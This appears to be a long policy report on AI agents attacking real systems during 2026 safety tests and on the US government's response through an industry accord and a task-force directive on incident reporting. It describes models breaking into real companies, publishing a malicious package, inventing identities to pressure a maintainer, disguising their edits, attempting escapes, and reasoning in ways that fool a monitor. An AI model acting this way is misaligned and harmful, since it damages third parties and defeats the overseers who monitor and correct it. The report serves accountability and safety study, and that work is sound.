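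Confusion about what was real does not explain this case, because one agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". The intrusion went ahead anyway. METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their findings on August 26.

OpenAI disclosed a second case on August 4, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In a test by an outside company, Irregular, OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake. They broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack.

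### Anthropic's four incidents

Irregular also supplied the test environments where Anthropic's incidents happened. Anthropic reported three of the incidents on July 30. On September 9 it reported a fourth, which its first transcript search had missed.

All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic uses to measure a model's hacking ability before release. In their prompts, the models were told that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. Neither company had noticed that the machines were online, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between the two.

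- Claude Opus 4.7 could not get the answer from its fictional target and found a real company with nearly the same name. In four runs it broke into the company's systems, where it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.
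- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down on schedule. The model went looking for it on the internet, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped once it recognised the company as real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target in January. It tried to end the task, but a faulty setting kept the command from working, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. It broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information.

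The January incident became public more than seven months after it happened. The victims, like the State Department and the Philadelphia police later, were slow to notice. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had detected anything.

### What the models understood about their surroundings

In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the test set-up. The models had read that they were offline, so they could "arguably reasonably" take the systems they found for simulations. On September 9 Anthropic revised this view and identified two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. It also conceded that it should not have relied only on what Claude had written to make such strong claims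 about what Claude believed.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the registry were real, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was acting on a real system, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, without the rest of the run, to another copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said that the system was real for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

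Recognising that a system was real might not have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the registry was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the server was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package there, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

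A reminder to stay within the task's limits also worked, but not for long. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more steps since reading it.

Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the company's site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

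Anthropic then built simulations based on the summer's incidents and tested eight models in them. In a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, it counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In ordinary software tasks, it counted attempts to escape the test environment.

| Model | Hacking exercise: runs with a severely harmful action | Software tasks: runs with an escape attempt |
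|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise. Anthropic also calls it the model most likely to attempt an escape, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's own figures.

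These percentages do not measure how often the models would misbehave in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke them. In every harmful run in the hacking exercise, the model had correctly written that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do on a website it believed was real.

Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it identified a decision that probably made the behaviour worse. The company had trained two versions of the model. One was trained on a few exercises meant to teach it limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

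Biased reasoning can also mislead the software meant to catch it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. A monitor could make the same mistake if a model wrote that it was filling in a practice form.

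Anthropic did this analysis itself and relied heavily on language models to classify what its models had written. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

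### The British test, where internet access was deliberate

AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, and had seven models attack them in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and so the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs acted against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

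In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a real open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes, into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

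AISI's security team noticed on July 28 that data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. It stopped the runs within an hour, and AISI published its report a week later. This was much faster than in the cases Anthropic found in old transcripts, because AISI had an alarm that went off during the test, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

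The instructions did not forbid the agents from using the open internet or deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task within the rules.

On October 23, Anthropic and AISI published separate studies of Mythos 5's behaviour in the test. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently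 attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

Both studies found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they explain newer models' better behaviour differently. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. In September, Anthropic reported some evidence for the first explanation: a version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises about limits showed less biased reasoning than the final model. But Anthropic measured this in simulations too, so the result does not rule out the second explanation.

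Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This is good advice, because Mythos 5 easily concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in hacking simulations and found that it attacked outsiders more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The same post lists a case at Meta, which Reuters reported on August 5, among recent real incidents.

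### Whether the visa model could have thought the site was fake

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the accidental internet access in the July 30 incidents from the deliberate access in the British test. The difference matters when judging a model's mistakes, because operators who wrongly tell a model that there is no internet give it a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If a configuration error gives the model access anyway, the instruction still applies.

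In the visa case, the model's access to the live web appears to have been intended. The accounts mention no faulty connection and no prompt telling the model that it was offline. The company's decision to switch off live access for all its internal evaluations also suggests that such access had been routine. But if the account of the mock form is right, the testers intended the model to stay on that form, not to visit the State Department's site. It is unclear why a test with its own mock form needed the live web.

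The explanation that the model did not know the site was real is weaker if its access was intended. Public accounts do not report anyone telling it that everything it could reach was simulated. According to DoNews's summary of a New York Times account, the model also went from the mock form to the website that provides the official one. If it was looking for the official form, it had presumably noticed some difference between the two.

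The explanation is still possible, because part of the test was simulated. Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its hacking exercise was a simulation, then assumed the real internet was simulated too. A model that starts on a mock government form could make the same mistake when it reaches the real one. Anthropic suspects that its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations.

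In some simulated environments during training, Mythos 5 entered invented personal or financial information in application forms and wrote that this was acceptable because nothing there was real. Doing the same on the State Department's website would produce false visa applications. The model in the visa case was probably a different one, and there is no public evidence that it had learned to do this.

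Even if the model wrote in the visa transcripts that the site was only a test, that would not be enough to show that it was honestly mistaken. Mythos 5 made such statements about real people in the British test, where it was deliberately given internet access. In Anthropic's replays, signs that a system was real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did.

Anthropic could get better evidence by repeating its September experiments on the visa runs. It could show the official page to another copy of the model, without the rest of the task, and ask whether the page was real. It could also replay the runs in a simulation, with a clear notice that the form would go to the US government. If the model still submitted the form, it would be harder to explain the 20 applications by saying the model didn't know they were real.

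## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

AI agents had reached federal systems before Anthropic reported the visa applications. In September 2026 Nextgov, a news site on government technology, reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and tried to hack an Education Department website. On September 29, President Trump hosted the leaders of the largest American AI companies at the White House, and six of the companies signed an accord with him. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event. The task force that Trump announced five days later reflects the same preference.

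### What the six companies promised

Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business, which some accounts still call xAI). Trump published the text on his social network, Truth Social, the same day, according to *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI models and rent computing power to other developers. The chipmaker AMD did not sign either, although its chief executive attended the White House lunch that day.

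Anthropic signed one day after it discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and eight days before the police say it told them.

The companies promised to strengthen their internal security controls, accept independent safety evaluations and have their boards oversee the development of frontier models, according to Vinh Nguyen's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations, is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. The Indian news agency ANI describes four layers of control and also mentions internal monitoring in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal).

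The design resembles what banks call the "three lines of defence". The staff who take a risk have to control it, a separate team monitors them, auditors check the work of both, and the board is responsible for the whole. In the visa case, the researchers who set up the test would have had to keep the model from using the real form. A monitoring team would have looked for any forms it submitted anyway, and outside auditors would have checked whether that monitoring worked.

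But these layers pass information only to people inside the company and to its auditors. The State Department would still have depended on Anthropic to tell it about the applications. The accord probably contains no specific promise to report incidents to the government or to the people affected. Eight days after the signing, Nguyen recommended that the task force and the companies work out notification procedures for major incidents, which he would have had little reason to do if the accord already included them. He was thinking of national security and cybersecurity cases such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, so a false visa form might not count as major even under his proposal.

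The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it was "almost like a constitution in a way", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). The comparison is poor because courts can enforce a constitution. Newsweek's commentary, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), objected that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with corporate boardrooms.

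A company that broke its promise could still suffer for it. Nvidia needs export licences to sell its most advanced chips to China, and several other signatories sell software to federal agencies, so none of them would want to anger the president. That gives the White House leverage, but it depends on what the president cares about at the time and works badly for incidents that nobody outside the company has heard of.

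### Whether the accord is the "memorandum of understanding"

In their statement of October 9, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with AI developers, most likely meaning the accord. A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do, usually without making a contract, and the accord fits that description. The accord was also only ten days old at the time, and Nguyen presents the Force as the government's effort to put it into practice.

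Another candidate is the pair of memoranda of understanding that OpenAI and Anthropic each signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The memoranda gave the institute access to new models for testing. They fit the name better than the accord does, but they date from the previous administration and were made with a single agency for a narrower purpose. The Force's leaders would have had less reason to cite them in a message to the whole industry.

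Identifying the memorandum as the accord is therefore still an inference, though a fairly safe one. If so, the leaders cited a voluntary pledge in a statement about what companies were obliged to do.

### The executive order of the same day

Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which renamed AI, applies to federal agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until Congress or an agency changes them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

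The order's definition of SI includes everything that counts as AI under the federal National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The Act's definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

Trump also told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a legal definition of SI to propose to Congress. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave him 60 days, until November 28. Wiley expects the new term to spread to federal procurement documents and guidance, and warns that federal language may come to differ from the terms in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

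Some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, even though Trump had called people who do not use the new term "the enemy" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

These instructions give the Force no basis for demanding reports from Anthropic or anyone else. The order could matter later, because a law on incident reporting would have to define the systems it covers, and Congress might borrow Kratsios's definition. If that definition were as broad as it is now, the law would need a further limit to avoid requiring reports from the makers of spam filters.

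### The Force's leaders and its legal basis

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on Sunday, October 4. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) links the announcement to his meeting with the AI companies the week before. He named four officials to lead it:

- **Jay Clayton**, the chair, is Director of National Intelligence, which means he coordinates the US intelligence agencies. He used to chair the SEC, which regulates financial markets.
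- **Andrew Ferguson** chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law.
- **Scott Kupor** directs the Office of Personnel Management, which handles hiring and employment policy for the federal civil service. He was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.
- **Emil Michael**, a vice chair, is an undersecretary at the Pentagon and a former Uber executive.

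Of the four, only Ferguson runs an agency with broad legal power over private companies. The FTC can order a company to answer questions about its business, and it can act against one that deceives its customers. It could conceivably use the second power against a signatory that advertised its commitments under the accord and then ignored them. But the Force would not gain these powers through Ferguson's membership. Clayton's office can collect and share intelligence about AI threats but does not regulate AI developers. Michael can influence companies that want military contracts, and Kupor's agency has authority over the government's workforce.

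It is not clear what legal instrument, if any, created the Force. The executive order of September 29 came five days earlier and dealt with another subject. The documented steps are Trump's announcement and a charter that the Force adopted at its first meeting. Trump may also have signed an order or memorandum.

A president can have four of his officials work together to study AI and advise him just by announcing it, without a statute or formal order. But he generally needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. An executive order creating the Force would not supply that authority. It would help mainly by naming the statute, if there is one, that authorizes the Force's demands.

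The charter does not settle whether the Force has legal authority either. Federal law requires charters for many advisory committees with outside members, but it exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials. If the Force is one of these, its charter is probably a statement of its purpose and working methods, and a group cannot give itself power over others by adopting such a statement.

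### The first meeting

The Force held its first official meeting on Thursday, October 15. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that adopting the charter gave the Force 120 days to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. Counted from October 15, that period ends on February 12, 2027.

The members agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It is to cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". The visa applications fit most naturally in the last area, because the danger was that the model acted without permission, and it needed no knowledge of hacking or biology to fill in a public form.

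Within the Force, Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord, while Michael is in charge of building a system for AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This split is a further small sign that incident reporting was not already part of the accord, though the Force may just have wanted to divide up a large job.

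Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in a Bloomberg report, which is Stan's source. There is little reason to doubt this account, because the administration had just told companies their cooperation was "not optional" and would have gained by announcing that it planned new rules. Clayton told CNBC the next day that the meeting had been "very good" and had built on the accord.

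Trump has said that the Force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That would include people who are affected by AI but were not present on September 29, though being consulted would not give them a vote on the Force's recommendations.

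### The case for self-regulation with government involvement

Nguyen argues that self-regulation can work for AI if the government takes part. He expects Clayton to implicitly approve the six companies' setting up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes standards for its own members. The organisation would set safety specifications and incident-response standards, while the Force would offer voluntary guidance and check that these rules served national security and the public.

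Clayton's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. He supervised it as SEC chair, so he knows how a government agency can monitor an industry body without doing all of its work.

One advantage of this approach is speed. The Force first met just 16 days after the accord was signed, and Congress could hardly have passed a law in that time. A private body can also revise a standard within weeks, which is useful when developers release new models every few months.

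The companies also have information that officials lack, such as Anthropic's transcripts, which show how often its models ignore an instruction and which safeguards stop them. An official writing rules without this information might ban live internet access in tests, although the false police tip may not have come from what Anthropic counts as a test. A group of developers that compared cases would be more likely to see that the problem also arises in ordinary work.

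The companies have to talk to each other to do this, and Trump has encouraged them to. Nguyen points to what he calls an overlooked concession, a line inviting AI companies to "meet regularly" to set standards and best practices. Only a couple of weeks earlier, Trump had spoken of watching the industry closely "through the Department of Justice". Competitors who agree on common standards risk violating antitrust law, which the Justice Department and the FTC enforce. The president's encouragement makes a prosecution less likely, but it does not change the law or stop private parties from suing.

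Nguyen attaches several conditions to his support. He writes that nobody will trust the six companies if they decide for themselves what safety means and who judges it. He thinks they would measure three things: how far AI can automate its own development, how capable it is in fields such as hacking and biology, and how well people can control it. To widen the list, he wants a national laboratory or similar research centre to represent the security agencies, and a technology policy group to represent civil society. Banks and hospitals that use AI should be able to join the new body, and foreign partners such as the UK AI Security Institute should have a forum in it. If the companies rejected these groups' advice, the groups could appeal to a government overseer.

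### The case against

The FINRA comparison also shows the main weakness of the design. Stockbrokers cannot leave FINRA, because federal law requires most firms that trade for the public to belong to it. FINRA can fine or expel members, and expulsion puts a broker out of business. The SEC must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body founded on the accord would have none of this legal backing. A company that disliked a standard could ignore it or leave, and Microsoft and Amazon would not have to join.

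The Force has the same problem, because it has no publicly stated powers of its own. It can ask a company for transcripts, but no announced rule entitles it to get them or to punish a refusal. Companies will often agree anyway, as Anthropic did when it told the government about the visa applications, but their consent is least reliable when disclosure would delay a product or invite a lawsuit. Even a willing company can withhold information, as Anthropic did with its incident count.

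Consent also affects what the standards will cover. Companies have an interest in rules they already meet, and the AI body's six initial members, all large companies, could agree on requirements that are easy for them but costly for a smaller rival. Nguyen warns of such capture and notes that FINRA guards against it with thousands of members and independent directors.

Supporters could answer that the design is only a first stage. ANI reports that the accord leaves room for federal legislation, and Nguyen expects the Force to assess whether the government needs new executive or legislative powers to oversee the industry's body. This defence is reasonable as long as the Force takes up the question. It has until February to do so, and new rules were not on the agenda of its first meeting.

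## The directive of October 9 to report and repair incidents

The Super Intelligence Force was five days old and had not yet adopted its charter when its leaders told AI companies to report and repair incidents. They seem to have written the statement within hours of Anthropic's disclosure, which it dates to "earlier today", and the version that Curi and colleagues printed in full has slips such as "effected systems". The statement is about 300 words long and contains no definitions, deadlines or citations of law. But it marked a change of tone. Gold called it a "rare effort" by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI firms, and Curi and colleagues wrote that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary "at least in name".

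### What the leaders demanded

The leaders addressed some demands to Anthropic and others to every AI company.

| Duty | Anthropic | All AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "Immediate and full transparency" towards the organisations involved and the public | Disclose incidents involving their models immediately |
| Repair | Provide "remediation services" immediately to affected organisations and harmed Americans | Take swift action to remedy "any and all harm" |
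| Law enforcement | Cooperate fully with federal and state authorities | The same |
| Prevention | Work with affected organisations and add "concrete safeguards" | The same |

The leaders used the word "must" only once, in the sentence that tells companies to disclose incidents and remedy the harm. They wrote that they "expect" something four times. The phrase "not optional" refers to the "notification and remediation process", so on a close reading the strongest language does not cover cooperating with the police or adding safeguards.

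Only Anthropic had to inform the public, and not all the affected organisations wanted full transparency. Anthropic's report of the same day said that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but it did not name the organisations, partly at their request. If "full" transparency includes names, Anthropic could have provided it only by going against the wishes of organisations its models had affected.

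"Remediation services" is a phrase from data breaches, where it usually means credit monitoring or help with identity theft for people whose data leaked. It fits the visa case poorly. The State Department controls its own records, so Anthropic could help most by supplying the confirmation numbers and the names on the forms, which would let the department delete or flag those records. Anyone whose real details the model used would also need to know about it. The demand to Anthropic mentions only "harmed Americans", but the general demand has no such limit and would cover a foreign applicant too.

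Full cooperation with law enforcement could harm a company. A company can normally ask investigators for a subpoena before handing over internal records, and the leaders may have meant that it should give this up. They had also just called the use of government systems "fraudulent", so a company would worry that a prompt and detailed report could become evidence against it.

The leaders wanted safeguards that "ensure these failures do not reoccur". No developer can promise that of a language model, though it can make a repeat less likely. Two days after the directive, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported Anthropic's cut to live web access, which is a safeguard of this kind.

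### What the directive leaves open

The leaders did not define "incident". The phrase "incidents involving their models" could cover a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours, or only the unauthorised use of other people's systems, which prompted the statement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, described the same difficulty in comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of an incident serious enough to report. The institute argued that such definitions determine whether a rule is enforceable.

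One possible definition comes from *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a July paper by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI. The paper recommends that companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Its examples include unexpected events and failures of safety measures, even when nobody is harmed. This definition would cover the visa applications but not the wrong opening hours. The paper also warns against conditions that a company can check only by investigating, because the purpose of a report is to bring out that information. A rule limited to "fraudulent" use would have this fault, since the company would have to work out what its model had understood before it knew whether to report.

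The general demand does not name a recipient either. A company could tell the affected organisation, the Force, the police or the public, and might reasonably think that one of these was enough. On October 9 the Force had not announced any channel for reports. The following week, Michael took on the job of building one. According to Stan, the channel should warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. A false entry on a public form would have to count as one of the "other issues".

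The leaders also did not say whether the government would keep reports confidential. Arnold and Llerena think a reporting law needs clear confidentiality rules to protect companies' intellectual property, and they suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some of their reports. Without such rules, a company's lawyers will tend to put as little as possible in writing.

Curi and colleagues report that the requirements apply to all AI companies. This would include Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, as well as start-ups with a handful of staff. The words "their models" put the duty on the developer, who may not have the records. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the institute's own security team raised the alarm. If a travel agency used Claude to fill in visa forms and Claude invented an applicant, the agency would probably notice before Anthropic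 did. The developer of a model that anyone can download may never learn what the model has done on other people's computers.

Curi and colleagues also noted that the leaders did not say how they would enforce the demands or what penalties they had in mind. The closest the leaders came was a warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated".

### Whether reporting is legally "not optional"

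The directive arguably created no legal duty. A private company must report something to the federal government only if a statute, a contract or a lawful agency order requires it, and the leaders cited none of these. They wrote about the government's responsibility to protect its systems and the Force's determination to fulfil its own, and they mentioned a memorandum of understanding with AI developers.

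The first premise is well established. Calling the duty a "critical national security obligation" does not create an exception to it, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The second premise proves less than it seems to, because officials often leave legal details out of press statements. The leaders may have had a legal basis that they did not mention.

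A statute would be the strongest basis. Some laws already require reports of certain incidents, but they bind companies whether or not the Force repeats them, and they may not cover cases like these. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose even its models' intrusion at Hugging Face, which was far more serious than submitting 20 false forms. In August, lawmakers proposed the Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to report incidents and failures to the government, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office. They would have had less reason to propose this if federal law had already imposed a general duty to report.

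The administration could also try to require incident reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report the results of their safety tests, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The leaders of the Force did not invoke the law, and the reports required under Biden went to the Commerce Department, which none of the four leaders runs.

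A contract is a weaker basis. The memorandum the leaders mentioned is most likely the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a December Semafor article that still called the accord "nonbinding". Even if the accord were binding, it would apply only to the six companies that signed it.

The government does have other agreements with AI developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Such an agreement, or a contract to sell software to a federal agency, could include a promise to report incidents, but it would bind only the company that signed it, on the terms that company had accepted. A critic quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) objected that "regulating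 by contract" gives huge power to whichever agency negotiates the contract.

The remaining possibility is an order from an agency, and among the Force's leaders only Ferguson comes close to having the power to issue one. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, and it could order AI developers to list their incidents in the same way. But the commission votes before sending such orders to named companies, and a statement Ferguson signs with three officials from other agencies cannot replace that procedure. Michael's department, the Pentagon, can require its contractors to report security breaches, but Anthropic was not working for it when the model filled in visa forms.

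On the eve of the Force's creation, the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), wrote that the Force was to report on AI and determine the federal government's responsibility. This is a task for an advisory body, yet the leaders' statement assumed an answer to part of the question they had just been asked to study.

The directive therefore fails as a legal order. It makes better sense as a warning from people who can cause trouble for a company in other ways.

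### Why companies might comply anyway

Defenders of the directive can reply that its legal force hardly matters, because no large AI developer would risk defying the White House. Events earlier in 2026 support this argument.

By May, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Officials then threatened Anthropic with export controls. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said Anthropic had given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to its Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without needing a threat.

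In June the government acted after learning of a way to bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that officials first called to request that the model be taken down within 90 minutes, without giving details. A government letter then barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of its models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers. The company thought the flaw was minor, but it complied before raising its objections.

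Other developers felt the pressure too. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported in early July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company held daily technical discussions with the government about its release. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model has a strong reason to report an incident, regardless of its lawyers' view of the directive.

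This is a good prediction about large developers, but leverage is a poor substitute for a rule. It fails when nobody outside the company knows of an incident, and it is weaker against a small developer with no federal customers and no frontier model awaiting release.

The government also has less leverage over the companies because it depends on them. Federal agencies started testing Mythos while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court, and the White House then began to repair relations with the company.

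The June episode could even discourage reporting. According to the Wall Street Journal, which Just Security cites, the government's letter followed concerns that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House. A developer could conclude that it should be careful about who hears of a flaw in its model, because the news may lead to a shutdown within hours. A reporting law could counter this by specifying in advance what the government may do with a report, which the directive does not do.

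### Was October 8 "immediate"?

Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications the day before the leaders issued their statement, so it cannot have broken the directive by reporting them late. The case is still a useful test of the directive's wording, because the length of the delay depends on the point from which it is measured.

| Start of the clock | Time until Anthropic told the State Department |
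|---|---|
| The May application | 130 to 160 days |
| The August applications | 38 to 68 days |
| Anthropic's report on its wider transcript search, September 9 | 29 days |
| Discovery in late September | 8 to 17 days |
| End of the technical review | Probably a day or less |

Counting the reporting deadline from the act would make almost any company late, since nobody can report an incident they do not know about, but it would give developers a reason to watch their models more closely. A softer rule would count from when the company should have known. When Anthropic published the results of its wider search on September 9, it said the search had included many evaluations outside cybersecurity. If the visa runs were among them, which is still unknown, the company had the evidence at least 29 days before it told the department.

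The last row is an inference from the Philadelphia case, in which Anthropic said it notified the police as soon as its technical review was complete. If the same review covered the visa applications, Anthropic could call its notice immediate by counting from the end of the review. That starting point is a problem because the company decides how long the review takes.

It is most natural to count from discovery. The leaders mentioned the discoveries in late September, although they did not accuse the company of delay. Eight days is not immediate in any ordinary sense. Anthropic did need to check that the forms had reached the government, because a model can write that it has submitted a form when it has not, but that check should take hours or perhaps a day or two. The 2022 act on cyber incidents gives companies 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has happened, and California's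 AI law gives them 15 days from discovery. Under those limits, Anthropic would have missed the 72-hour deadline but could have met the 15-day one if it found the applications on or after September 23.

To reconcile speed with accuracy, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company could send a simple notice first and a thorough account later when a quick report would interfere with dealing with the incident. In the visa case, a message of two or three sentences in September would have let the department look for the forms while Anthropic was still reading transcripts.

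A reporting deadline that runs from discovery has its own weakness, because a company that searches less will discover less. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them. The directive has the same gap, because it calls for immediate disclosure of incidents but does not require companies to look for them. Anthropic found its October cases because it had chosen to search.

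### Reactions

Anthropic's main public response was its October 9 report, which it presented as part of an effort to publish more often on its models' behaviour, in addition to the documents it issues with each new model and every few months. By then it had told the agencies and the White House, so it had already done most of what the leaders demanded, but it had not named the organisations.

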